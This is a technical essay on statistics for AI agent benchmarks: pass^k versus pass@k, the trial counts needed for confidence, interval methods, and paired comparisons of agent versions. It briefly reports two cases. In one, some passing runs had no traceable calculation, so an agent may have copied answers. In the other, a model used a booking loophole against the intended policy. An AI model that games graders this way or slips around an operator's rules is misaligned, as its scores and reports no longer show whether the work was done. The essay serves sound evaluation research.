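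Money also limits k. In 2024, one attempt at a τ-bench shop task cost Yao and colleagues $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. Eight attempts at all 115 tasks would therefore have cost about $560.

The table shows the pass rate an agent needs on a single trial of a task to have a 90% chance of passing k trials in a row.

| k | Where the number comes from | Per-trial success rate needed |
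|---|---|---|
| 3 | Claw-Eval | 96.5% |
| 8 | τ-bench | 98.7% |
| 20 | Thinkingbox | 99.5% |
| 30 | A nightly job for a month | 99.6% |
| 168 | An hourly job for a week | 99.94% |

A small conventional k can therefore make an agent look more dependable than it will be over the number of runs its user needs. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task three times in a row has only a 35% chance of passing it 30 times in a row. The 35% figure holds only if the success rate stays the same all month, and the data and software around the agent may change.

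If k isn't based on how many times a task would really be repeated, the tester should choose it before seeing the results. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by about one percentage point at k = 1 and by 22 points at k = 20, so a tester who chooses k afterwards can make the gap look small or large.

### Brooker's criticism of pass@k

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. His example is a twenty-sided die on which only one face counts as a pass. The die passes 5% of the time, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. He concludes that some value of k, usually a fairly low one, can make anything look good.

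This is true of a die, but an agent may have no chance at some of a benchmark's tasks, and a larger k helps only on tasks it can sometimes do. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, passes 5.65% of trials on Thinkingbox, close to the rate of Brooker's die. If every task had that success rate, its pass@20 would be 69%. The measured value is 29%, because the model failed all 20 trials on 359 of the 507 tasks. A weaker model, MiniMax-M2.5, passed only three tasks at least once, so its score is low even at k = 20.

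Brooker's stronger point is that a user who tries an agent ten times and succeeds once concludes that it doesn't work. Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is involved in the retries, and asks anyone who uses it to justify the choice. The Thinkingbox failures support the requirement for reliable evaluators, since a crude evaluator would miss most of them.

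He also argues that pass^k is a much better metric because agents carry out several steps and users are happy only when all of them work. This goes too far, because a benchmark that grades the finished task already counts a failure at any step in pass@1. If a booking takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole booking succeeds about 77% of the time, and pass@1 is that 77%. The pass^k score instead measures the chance of completing k bookings, which is 77% raised to the power k.

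The arithmetic behind Brooker's complaint also applies to pass^k, with passes and failures swapped. If 19 faces of the die pass and one fails, the die passes 95% of the time, but its pass^25 is 28% and its pass^100 is 0.6%. A large enough k can therefore make any agent that sometimes fails look bad.

Pass@1 should be the main score unless one failure ruins a whole series of attempts. Brooker defends pass^k on the grounds that users are unforgiving, but a company that processes 20 refunds and gets one wrong usually has only one customer to compensate. Pass@1 describes that loss, while pass^20 counts the whole series as a failure. Pass^k is still useful as a second score, because agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in how many tasks they do dependably.

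### Published results

To interpret a pass^k score, a reader needs to know the number of tasks, the number of trials per task (n), k and the formula used to compute the score. When n equals k, the clearest report is a count of the tasks that the agent passed in every trial, in only some trials and in none.

The early results came from much weaker agents, such as GPT-4o. In 2024, it scored about 61% on single trials of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, but just under 25% at k = 8. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. At the hardest level, the agent reads the instructions, installs the software, runs the code and must answer every question about the output correctly to pass.

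Siegel and colleagues gave their own agent, built on GPT-4o, three attempts at each of 45 papers. It passed 14 papers at least once (a pass@3 of 31.1%) and four every time (a pass^3 of 8.9%). It passed 29 of the 135 trials, or 21.5%. Twelve of those passes came from the four papers it passed every time, and the other 17, more than half, came from papers it failed at least once.

Sediqin and colleagues found a similar split in 2026. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The model passed 19.3% of single runs, and it passed all five runs on 13.8% of tasks. The two percentages look close because it never passed 63 of the tasks. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. All five runs finished on only these 87 of 108 tasks, so the result may leave out some of the least stable tasks.

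They also analysed public leaderboard runs of newer models on version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, where each task is either passed or failed. The table compares the earliest run of each of the 66 tasks with all five runs. It excludes runs that stopped because of infrastructure faults.

| Model | Tasks passed in the first run | Tasks passed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |
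| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 (65%) | 22 (33%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 (56%) | 26 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 (52%) | 22 (33%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 (29%) | 8 (12%) |

Fable 5.1 passed six more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol in the first run, but four fewer when counting only tasks passed in every run. Each leaderboard entry used its own scaffold and settings, so these results compare whole systems. A difference of four tasks out of 66 is also too small to show which system is more dependable.

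Thinkingbox has more tasks and more trials. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks, and eight of the models appear below. The share of tasks a model passes in all 20 trials is the unbiased estimate of its pass^20.

| Model | Pass@1 | Passed all 20 trials | Mixed results | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 |
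| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 (20.1%) | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 18 (3.6%) | 411 | 78 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, so that score alone gives no reason to prefer either. But Astra usually gives the same result on a task all 20 times, whether right or wrong, while Kimi-K3 succeeds occasionally on nearly every task. A company that wants to automate the dependable tasks and leave the rest to staff would choose Astra. One that can check results reliably and retry without harm would choose Kimi-K3, whose pass@20 of 93.9% is the highest of the 18.

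These models might rank differently under other settings. Most of them ran at medium reasoning effort with each reply capped at 4,096 tokens, and a model that benefits from longer reasoning would do worse under that cap.

### What pass^k leaves out

When k equals n, a task with one failure in 20 trials scores zero, the same as a task with 20 failures. Kimi-K3's 408 mixed tasks therefore count the same as the 31 it never passed. If a developer improved an agent from no passes to 19 on every task, pass@1 would rise from 0% to 95%, but this score would stay at zero.

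The score also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose one agent fails 5% of refund requests by handing them to staff, which costs $5 each time, and another fails 1% by paying the wrong customer, which costs $500. The second agent has a pass^8 of 92%, against 66% for the first, but its failures cost an average of $5 per request, compared with $0.25 for the first. Princeton reports that incorrect charges and refunds are the most common safety violations among the agents it tested. Someone choosing an agent for this kind of work needs to record what each failure did and multiply the cost of each kind of failure by how often it happens.

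The score also gives no credit for partial success. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants a wrong address corrected in all of their orders, and the agent stops after checking one. Yao and colleagues attributed 19% of GPT-4o's failures in the shop tasks to this kind of incomplete work. On Thinkingbox, a hotel or travel task takes 8.8 actions on average, so an agent can do most of the work correctly and still fail. A failing score may be right for a group booking with one room missing, but a person could finish that booking faster than they could start again.

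Two agents with the same pass^k can differ widely in cost. On Thinkingbox's travel tasks, Claude Opus 5 processed roughly 500,000 tokens per trial and GPT-5.4 about 200,000. Failures can also cost more than successes. In CORE-Bench, the agent built on GPT-4o spent an average of $0.54 on tasks it passed and $2.59 on tasks it failed, often because it kept trying to install the same software until it reached the spending limit.

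Finally, repeated passes don't prove that an agent did the work each time. Sediqin and colleagues checked whether the answers in passing runs on Agents' Last Exam could be traced to a calculation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 of 21 passing runs contained no traceable calculation, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. An agent that passes every trial by copying a value from the instructions still gets a perfect pass^k on that task.

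### A consistency score that rewards failure

Because pass^k counts only successes, it can't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Princeton's tracker measures this with a score called outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, the score is

(2p − 1)²

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. It is 1 if every trial has the same result and 0 if half of them pass. The table compares it with pass^3.

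| Success rate on the task | Pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that fails every trial of every task gets a perfect outcome consistency score, while one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task gets 0.64. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% on each task, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. The effect also appears on Princeton's tracker, where the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another agent succeeds 71.1% of the time and scores 0.71.

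Expanding the square gives 4p² − 4p + 1, so the benchmark's outcome consistency equals 4 × pass^2 − 4 × pass@1 + 1 and adds no information to those two scores. Publishing pass@1 and pass^2 lets readers calculate the consistency and see whether it comes from successes or failures.

Four readers independently noticed an error in an earlier version of the formula. It gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that passed four of five trials scored the same on that task as one that passed two. The corrected version replaces p with the observed success rate, because the Princeton team wants to describe the runs it saw rather than estimate the true success rate. As an estimate, the corrected score is too high on average. With five trials, a task with a true success rate of 0.5 scores 0.2 on average, when it should score 0.

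### How faulty tasks limit the score

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong for a task, an agent that handles the task correctly fails it on every trial, so its pass^k stays below 100% however reliable it is.

τ-bench's airline tasks are an example. Yao and colleagues tried to remove every ambiguity, yet Princeton lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys have the wrong passenger details or require the agent to cancel flights that the policy says it can't cancel. Other tasks are ambiguous, or refer to past dates that make the requested action impossible. Princeton also publishes results for the 26 tasks that remain after removing these.

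If no agent could pass any of the 24 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on the original set would be 26 out of 50, or 52%, for every k. The best pass@1 on the original set is 58.8%, so agents must sometimes pass the faulty tasks. The best pass@1 on the cleaned set is 83.1%.

The 13 agents in each list have an average pass@1 of 44% on the original set and 62% on the cleaned one. If they are the same agents, they passed about 25% of their trials on the faulty tasks. An agent that always passes the 26 sound tasks and passes each faulty one 25% of the time would have a pass@1 of 64% on the full set, a pass^3 of 53% and a pass^8 of 52%. The faulty tasks cause the whole 12-point fall from pass@1 to pass^8, though it looks like unreliability in the agent. Lucky passes on those tasks raise pass@1 but add almost nothing to pass^8.

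The fall depends on how those lucky passes are distributed. If the agent always passed six of the faulty tasks and never passed the other 18, all three scores would be 64%. The faulty tasks may also have been harder than the rest, in which case removing them makes the benchmark easier as well as fairer. In a set of 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

An answer key can also penalise an agent for behaving consistently. In the τ²-Bench case where Claude Opus 4.5 used the booking loophole, the answer key required the agent to refuse any change. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic as saying that this behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during development and disappeared when testers wrote a more explicit policy.

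Results from several agents can help separate faulty tasks from difficult ones. Claude Opus 5 failed every trial on 106 of Thinkingbox's tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 31, so at least 75 of the tasks that Opus 5 never passed have a solution that the grader accepts. A single pass doesn't prove that a task is fair, since an agent may pass an ambiguous task only when the simulated customer happens to phrase the request helpfully. The tasks that no agent passes are the best ones to check by hand first.

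## What a handful of trials can establish

If an agent books Mia Li's flight correctly in all five trials, the unbiased and plug-in estimates of its pass^5 on this task are both 1. But an agent with a per-trial success rate of only 0.7 would also pass all five trials 17% of the time.

When an agent passes five out of five trials, a tester can set a lower bound on its success rate by ruling out every rate that would make this result too unlikely, usually meaning a chance below 5%. An agent with success rate p passes all five trials with probability p^5, which is below 0.05 when p is below 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at least about 0.55. This confidence level means that testers who always compute the bound this way will set it above the true rate at most 5% of the time.

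The matching lower bound on pass^5 is 0.55^5, which is only 0.05. The bound is the same for k passes in k trials, whatever the value of k, because the chance of that result is pass^k itself. Eight passes in eight trials show that pass^8 is at least 0.05, and 20 in 20 show the same for pass^20. A run of k trials is a single observation of the event whose probability is pass^k, so we learn as much about pass^k from it as we learn about a coin's chance of landing heads from one flip.

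Establishing a stronger claim takes many more than k trials. To show that p is at least 0.9, the tester needs 29 straight passes, the shortest run that an agent with a rate of 0.9 would achieve less than 5% of the time. A pass^8 of at least 0.9 requires a p of at least 0.987, which takes 228 straight passes to establish.

| Passes without a failure | Lower bound on p | Lower bound on pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
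| 5 | 0.549 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.302 |
| 29 | 0.902 | 0.438 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.787 |
| 228 | 0.987 | 0.900 |

The number of straight passes needed to support a pass^k of 0.9 is about 28.4 times k, so the nightly job with k = 30 would need 853. For k = 8, the number is 228. At the 2024 price of $0.61 per attempt at a τ-bench shop task, 228 trials would cost about $139 for one task and $16,000 for all 115.

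If the tester allows one failure, the number of trials required rises from 29 to 46 for a p of 0.9, and from 228 to 361 for a pass^8 of 0.9. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because someone who plans 29 trials, sees one failure and continues to 46 gives the agent two chances to qualify. An agent with a true rate of 0.9 would then qualify about 7% of the time.

### Intervals for one task

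Three methods give a range for p after any number of passes. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, applies the reasoning above at both ends. Its lower end is the success rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at least the observed number of passes, and its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at most that number. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary.

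Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses a normal approximation. If the true pass rate were p, the observed pass rate over n trials would have a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The interval contains every value of p whose distance from the observed rate is at most 1.96 times the standard deviation calculated for that p.

To compute a Bayesian interval, one starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c passes in n trials, the updated distribution is then a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

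| Result | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.996 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.84 to 0.999 |

The exact lower bound for 5 passes in 5 trials is 0.48 here and was 0.55 earlier because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side. A tester who only wants to know whether an agent is reliable enough can use the one-sided bound, 0.55.

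To get a confidence interval for pass^k, the tester raises both ends of the interval for p, the chance of passing a single trial, to the power k. Since p^k rises with p, the new interval contains p^k exactly when the old one contains p, so the confidence level stays the same. For an agent that passes 4 of 5 trials, the exact interval for pass^5 runs from 0.002 to 0.975, which is almost the whole possible range.

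Raising the mean of p to the fifth power underestimates the expected pass^5, because the curve p^5 bends upwards. After 5 passes in 5 trials, the uniform prior gives p a mean of 6/7, or 0.857, and the fifth power of that is 0.463, while the expected pass^5 is 6/11, or 0.545. For k passes in k trials, the expected pass^k is (k+1)/(2k+1), which is just over a half for large k.

With so few trials, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior on p gives repeated success a low probability, with an expected pass^5 of 1/6 before the first trial. A tester who started with a Beta(9, 1) prior, which has a mean of 0.9, would get an expected pass^5 of 0.74 from the same five passes.

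### Why the usual error bar fails

Most published error bars use a simpler formula, r ± 1.96√(r(1−r)/n), where r is the observed pass rate, n is the number of trials, and the square root is the standard error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed.

After 5 passes in 5 trials, r is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. Five passes don't establish that the true rate is 1, but the formula uses the observed rate in place of the true one, and an agent whose true rate was 1 would show no variation. The standard error is also zero after 0 passes in 5 trials. Milletarì and Kundu point out that their variance formula for pass^k, when calculated with the observed rate, also gives zero in both cases.

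*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes the broader case against this approximation. The interval has zero width when the observed rate is 0 or 1, and it can extend past those limits when the rate is close to them. For 4 passes in 5 trials, it runs from 0.45 to 1.15. With five trials, all six possible results give an interval that either has zero width or includes impossible values.

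Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with known true success rates. They drew 100 rates evenly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. Even with 100 results, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, based on repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended level at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend them over the exact interval, which they consider too wide.

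That recommendation is based on an average over all success rates, but reliable agents have rates near 1. An agent with a true rate of 0.97 has a 14% chance of failing at least once in five trials. After one failure, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both have an upper limit of 0.96, so they exclude the true rate whenever the agent fails at least once. The exact interval still includes it after one failure. For a claim about one important task, the exact interval is the better choice, even though it is wider.

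### From one task to a benchmark

A handful of trials per task can establish much more about the average over many tasks than about any single task. Suppose an agent passes all five trials on each of 100 tasks. If the tasks' average pass^5 were 0.6, the probability of this result would be at most 0.6^100, or less than one in 10^22. The 5% rule gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.97, on the average pass^5, but the bound for each single task is still 0.05.

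Real results are mixed, so the tester needs to know how much each task's estimate varies. For the unbiased estimator of pass^k, Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance over repetitions of the experiment. It is the sum, for r from 1 to k, of

w(r) × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), where w(r) = C(k,r) × C(n−k,k−r) / C(n,k)

The formula follows from how the estimator averages over groups of k trials. If the tester picks two groups at random, w(r) is the probability that they share exactly r trials. Two such groups contain 2k − r different trials, which all pass with probability p^(2k−r). If the groups shared no trials, this probability would be p^(2k). The difference measures how much the shared trials make the two groups succeed or fail together.

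For example, take n = 5 trials, k = 3 and a success probability of p = 0.8 per trial. Two randomly chosen groups of three share one trial with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.6 and all three with probability 0.1. Weighting the covariance for each overlap by its probability gives a variance of 0.3 × 0.066 + 0.6 × 0.147 + 0.1 × 0.250 = 0.133. The standard deviation is therefore 0.36, which is very large for an estimate of a true pass^3 of 0.51. The standard deviation would be 0.25 with ten trials and 0.17 with 20.

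*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, with many trials, the variance of the pass@k estimator falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials. The result also holds for pass^k, with passes and failures swapped. The variance of a whole benchmark's score is the sum of the variances of the task estimates divided by M², where M is the number of tasks. The score for a hundred tasks like the one above, with five trials each, would have a standard error of 0.036.

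When n = k, there is only one group, so each task gives a single yes or no. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the share of tasks passed in every run as its direct measure of reliability. With only one group, the variance for a task is p^k(1 − p^k), and in the example the standard deviation rises to 0.50. The tester also can't estimate the repeat noise from these answers alone, because an agent with a 30% chance of a "yes" can give the same result as one with a 99% chance.

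One practical advantage of a yes or no is that the tester can stop at the first failure, since the answer for that task is already no. The share of yes answers is still an unbiased estimate of pass^k. With k = 8, an agent that passes half its trials needs about two trials per task on average instead of eight, and one that passes 90% needs 5.7. But the shortened runs no longer give an unbiased pass@1, because they end early only after a failure. Milletarì and Kundu cite an anonymous manuscript submitted to the ICLR 2027 conference, *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts*, as another analysis of how these estimators behave with limited trials.

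### These tasks, or tasks like them

So far the only source of uncertainty has been repeat noise. If a company wants an agent to perform the 20 procedures in its manual, and the benchmark contains all 20, it is the only source that matters. With enough trials, the tester could measure the agent's score on those tasks as precisely as the company wanted.

If the 20 tasks are a sample of the requests that customers will send, another 20 would have given a different score. This uncertainty comes from task heterogeneity, and running the same tasks again does nothing to reduce it. For tasks drawn independently from a larger population, the variance of the benchmark's score is

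(variance of p^k across tasks + average repeat variance per task) / M

More trials reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the difference with a simulated test of 20 tasks, each run 20 times. They drew each task's success rate uniformly from 0 to 1 and estimated a mean pass rate of 0.4825. The standard error was 0.073 when they grouped the trials by task, but 0.025 when they treated the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks. The second calculation overstates the precision almost threefold, because repeating one task gives no information about the others.

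The table applies their formulas to pass^3 for 20 tasks whose success rates are again drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The true pass^3 in the population is 0.25.

| Trials per task | Typical standard error for these 20 tasks | Standard error for tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Uncertainty about these 20 tasks falls by more than half when each gets 100 trials instead of 20, but uncertainty about other tasks hardly changes. Increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 100, with 20 trials each, would take the same total number of trials and reduce the uncertainty about other tasks from 0.068 to 0.030.

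Pooling all the trials can also make an interval too wide. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. They then computed intervals by treating each model's 495 runs per prompt as independent. The typical model's interval was about half the correct width for predicting results on new problems, and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems.

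The pooled interval is too wide for the fixed set because it treats differences in difficulty between tasks as noise. If an agent always passes half the tasks and never passes the other half, its score is exactly 50% in every repetition, yet the pooled formula still gives a standard error above zero. Zhou and colleagues' data were close to this extreme, since on average the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

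They also calculated how much repeated runs could help predict results on new problems. Unlimited runs of each problem would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with a single run. They recommend two or three runs in a pilot study and more problems after that. This advice concerns the mean pass rate on one-step coding problems at a low temperature. Repetition would help more with an agent that has mixed results on most tasks, as Kimi-K3 does on Thinkingbox. The unbiased estimate of pass^k also requires at least k trials of each task.

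Lowering the temperature can't replace repeated trials, because it changes the system being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The variation between repeats disappears, but the variance between questions triples. In this example, pass^3 would also rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

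### What no number of tasks can show

In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) studies what n trials per task can reveal about the spread of success rates across a fixed set of tasks. Ye finds that when k is much larger than n, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k. If an agent never passed a task in 20 trials, the task may be impossible, or the agent may succeed once in 1,000 attempts, and pass@k differs greatly between those two cases when k is large enough.

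For pass^k the argument is reversed, and the data give only an upper bound on the share of tasks with a success rate of exactly 1. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 passed all 20 trials on 44 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks. It failed at least once on the other 463, so this share is certainly no more than 8.7%. But it could be zero, because the agent might fail each of the 44 tasks once in 1,000 trials. Testing a thousand more tasks with 20 trials each would not rule that out.

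Ye's method finds every spread of success rates compatible with the number of tasks passed at least once, at least twice, and so on up to n times. It reports the lowest and highest scores these spreads would give. The guarantee applies to any number of tasks and trials and to any score that averages a bounded function of p. This includes pass^k, although Ye's examples concern pass@k and the share of tasks above a given success rate. In Ye's simulations, these intervals always contained the true value, while intervals from a bootstrap based on the plug-in estimate contained it less often than their stated confidence level in 41 of 135 settings.

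The guarantee makes the intervals wide. For a score similar to pass@k, the median interval was about 15 percentage points wide with 1,000 tasks and 32 trials per task, and 6 points wide with 128 trials per task. Few agent benchmarks are close to that size.

### Error bars for a small benchmark

Miller's method is simpler and covers what most readers care about, which is how the agent would do on similar tasks. The tester calculates one score per task, takes the standard deviation of those scores across tasks, and divides it by the square root of M. Miller designed this for mean scores, where each task's score is its average over several attempts, but it also works for pass^k if the tester uses C(c,k)/C(n,k) as the task's score. The tester doesn't need a separate term for repeat noise, because the differences between task scores already include it.

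This method still relies on the central limit theorem but applies it to tasks instead of trials. Bowyer and colleagues accept using the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. Many agent benchmarks are that small, and pass^k often brings the score close to zero, where the approximation is least accurate.

On CORE-Bench, for example, the agent built on GPT-4o passed all three trials on four of 45 papers, a pass^3 of 8.9%. The normal approximation gives an interval from 0.6% to 17.2%, while Wilson's method gives one from 3.5% to 20.7%. Wilson's method is suitable here because n = k, so each paper contributes one yes or no, as in the tests Bowyer and colleagues simulated. When n is larger than k, a task's score can be a fraction, so Wilson's formula no longer applies.

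Resampling whole tasks is a common choice in that case. On Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew 507 tasks at random from the 507, allowing repeats. They kept all 20 outcomes of each task together, which avoids the pooling error. For GPT-5.2 they report a pass^20 of 11.75%, with an interval from 9.02% to 14.48%.

But this interval measures only variation around the plug-in estimate and doesn't account for that estimate being too high on average. GPT-5.2 passed 44 of the 507 tasks every time, which gives an unbiased estimate of 8.7%, with a Wilson interval of 6.5% to 11.5%. The unbiased estimate is below the entire published interval.

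All of these methods also assume the tasks are independent. If an agent misreads an airline's baggage rule, it may fail every task that involves bags, and ten such tasks then provide little more evidence than one. Miller corrects for this by grouping related tasks and adding their shared variation to the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this tripled the standard error.

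Grouped error bars need many groups to be reliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, they were still too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group reached the intended coverage at every test size. An agent benchmark built from five business areas has too few groups for a reliable correction, so its results provide little evidence about performance in a sixth area.

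### Borrowing information from other tasks

Bayesian methods avoid the zero standard error, but applying them to one task at a time can give badly wrong results for a benchmark. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues ranked 11 reasoning models after eight trials per question and saw the order change with the ninth. They propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. In the simplest version, each question starts with a uniform prior, so c successes in n trials give an estimated success rate of (c+1)/(n+2). The method also gives an interval for the average over all questions.

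On four sets of competition mathematics problems, rankings by this estimate stabilized after fewer trials than rankings by pass@k. Hariri and colleagues show that, with a uniform prior, the estimate always ranks models in the same order as pass@1. The stability therefore comes from ranking by pass@1, and it doesn't carry over to pass^k, which can rank the same agents differently. Their software library, Scorio, also offers an interval for pass^k.

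The uniform prior can give poor estimates of average reliability when there are many tasks and few trials. For the earlier agent that passed all five trials on each of 100 tasks, a separate uniform prior for each task gives every task an expected pass^5 of 0.545. The interval for the average over all 100 tasks is narrow, from about 0.49 to 0.60, yet the results showed that this average was at least 0.97. The prior is vague about any one task, but across 100 tasks it strongly implies that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

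A better approach is to estimate that spread from the data. If an agent passes nearly every trial on 99 tasks, its five passes on the hundredth are more likely to reflect a high success rate than luck. Tironi and colleagues do this by fitting Beta distributions, a method they designed for both pass^k and pass@k. The fit also gives an interval for any k without further trials.

The intervals were tested on 20 models, using five trials on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, to predict pass^60. All 20 intervals contained the value calculated from 80 trials. They averaged 30 percentage points wide, so they could distinguish only models with very different scores. The test was also easy to pass, because the intervals allow for the variation expected from a new set of problems, while the 80-trial values came from the same 30. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the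 intervals for one model averaged less than three percentage points wide.

The intervals take the assumed shape of the distribution as correct, and they ignore the uncertainty in choosing how many Beta distributions to combine.

Other methods of this kind estimate pass@k. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues also fit a shared distribution to all the tasks, and test the method on coding problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a Beta distribution with an extra scale parameter to predict pass@k at large k. Averaging p^k over such a distribution gives an estimate of pass^k.

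However, a method that predicts pass@k well may still predict pass^k poorly. Tironi and colleagues show that if tasks' success rates follow a single Beta distribution, then for large k the chance of failing all k trials falls in proportion to k^(−a), and pass^k in proportion to k^(−b). The parameter a describes how many tasks have success rates near 0, and b how many have rates near 1. A method can therefore predict pass@k accurately even if it estimates b poorly.

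In one case, Verine and colleagues found it particularly informative to model tasks with a success rate of zero as a separate group. For pass^k, the corresponding group is the tasks that an agent never fails. If a tenth of the tasks belong to it, pass^k never drops below 10%, whereas under a single smooth Beta distribution it would fall toward zero as k grows.

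## Comparing two agents or two settings

Suppose the old and new versions of an agent each attempt the same 50 tasks three times. The old version passes all three trials on 20 tasks and the new one on 31, so pass^3 rises from 40% to 62%. The Wilson intervals are 28% to 54% for the old version and 48% to 74% for the new one. The intervals overlap, but the evidence that the new version is better may still be strong, depending on which tasks each version passed.

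### Why both sides should run the same tasks

If each version ran on its own sample of 50 tasks, the new one might score higher only because it drew easier tasks, and the standard error of the 22-point gain would be 9.8 points. When both versions run on the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. If the new version passes every trial on the same 20 tasks as the old one and on 11 more, the standard error of the gain is 5.9 points.

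Hariri and colleagues treat a gap as meaningful when the two models' Bayesian intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't account for both models running the same tasks, so it would miss a difference like this one.

Comparing task by task also shows losses that don't appear in an average. Further training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate in every business area of Thinkingbox, but Milletarì and Kundu found that the observed rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, rose on 291 and stayed the same on 90. Some of those falls are due to chance, but an operator who relies on particular tasks would want to check them.

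Both versions need new trials on every task. A developer who reruns only the tasks that the old version failed will see some of them pass by luck, even if the new version is no better. When Sediqin and colleagues reran 50 tasks with saved results, the tasks whose results varied tended to score lower if the saved result was a pass and higher if it was a failure. These effects cancelled out in the overall average. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a saved run is a poor baseline for some models.

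### McNemar's test: tasks gained and lost

McNemar's test (1947) compares yes-or-no results on matched pairs. Here the result for each task is whether the agent passed every trial. The tester counts the tasks gained, where only the new version passed every trial, and the tasks lost, where only the old version did. Tasks with the same result for both versions don't affect the test.

If the versions are equally reliable, each changed task is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. If the new version gained 11 tasks and lost none, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^11, or about 0.001. If it gained 16 and lost five, the net gain is again 11, but the p-value is about 0.027, the chance of a split at least that uneven in 21 tosses. Pass^3 rises by 22 points in both cases, so a reader can't judge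 the strength of the evidence from the two scores alone.

A common approximation divides the squared net change by the number of changed tasks and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. It gives a p-value of 0.016 for the 16–5 split. The exact calculation is just as easy and is safer when few tasks change.

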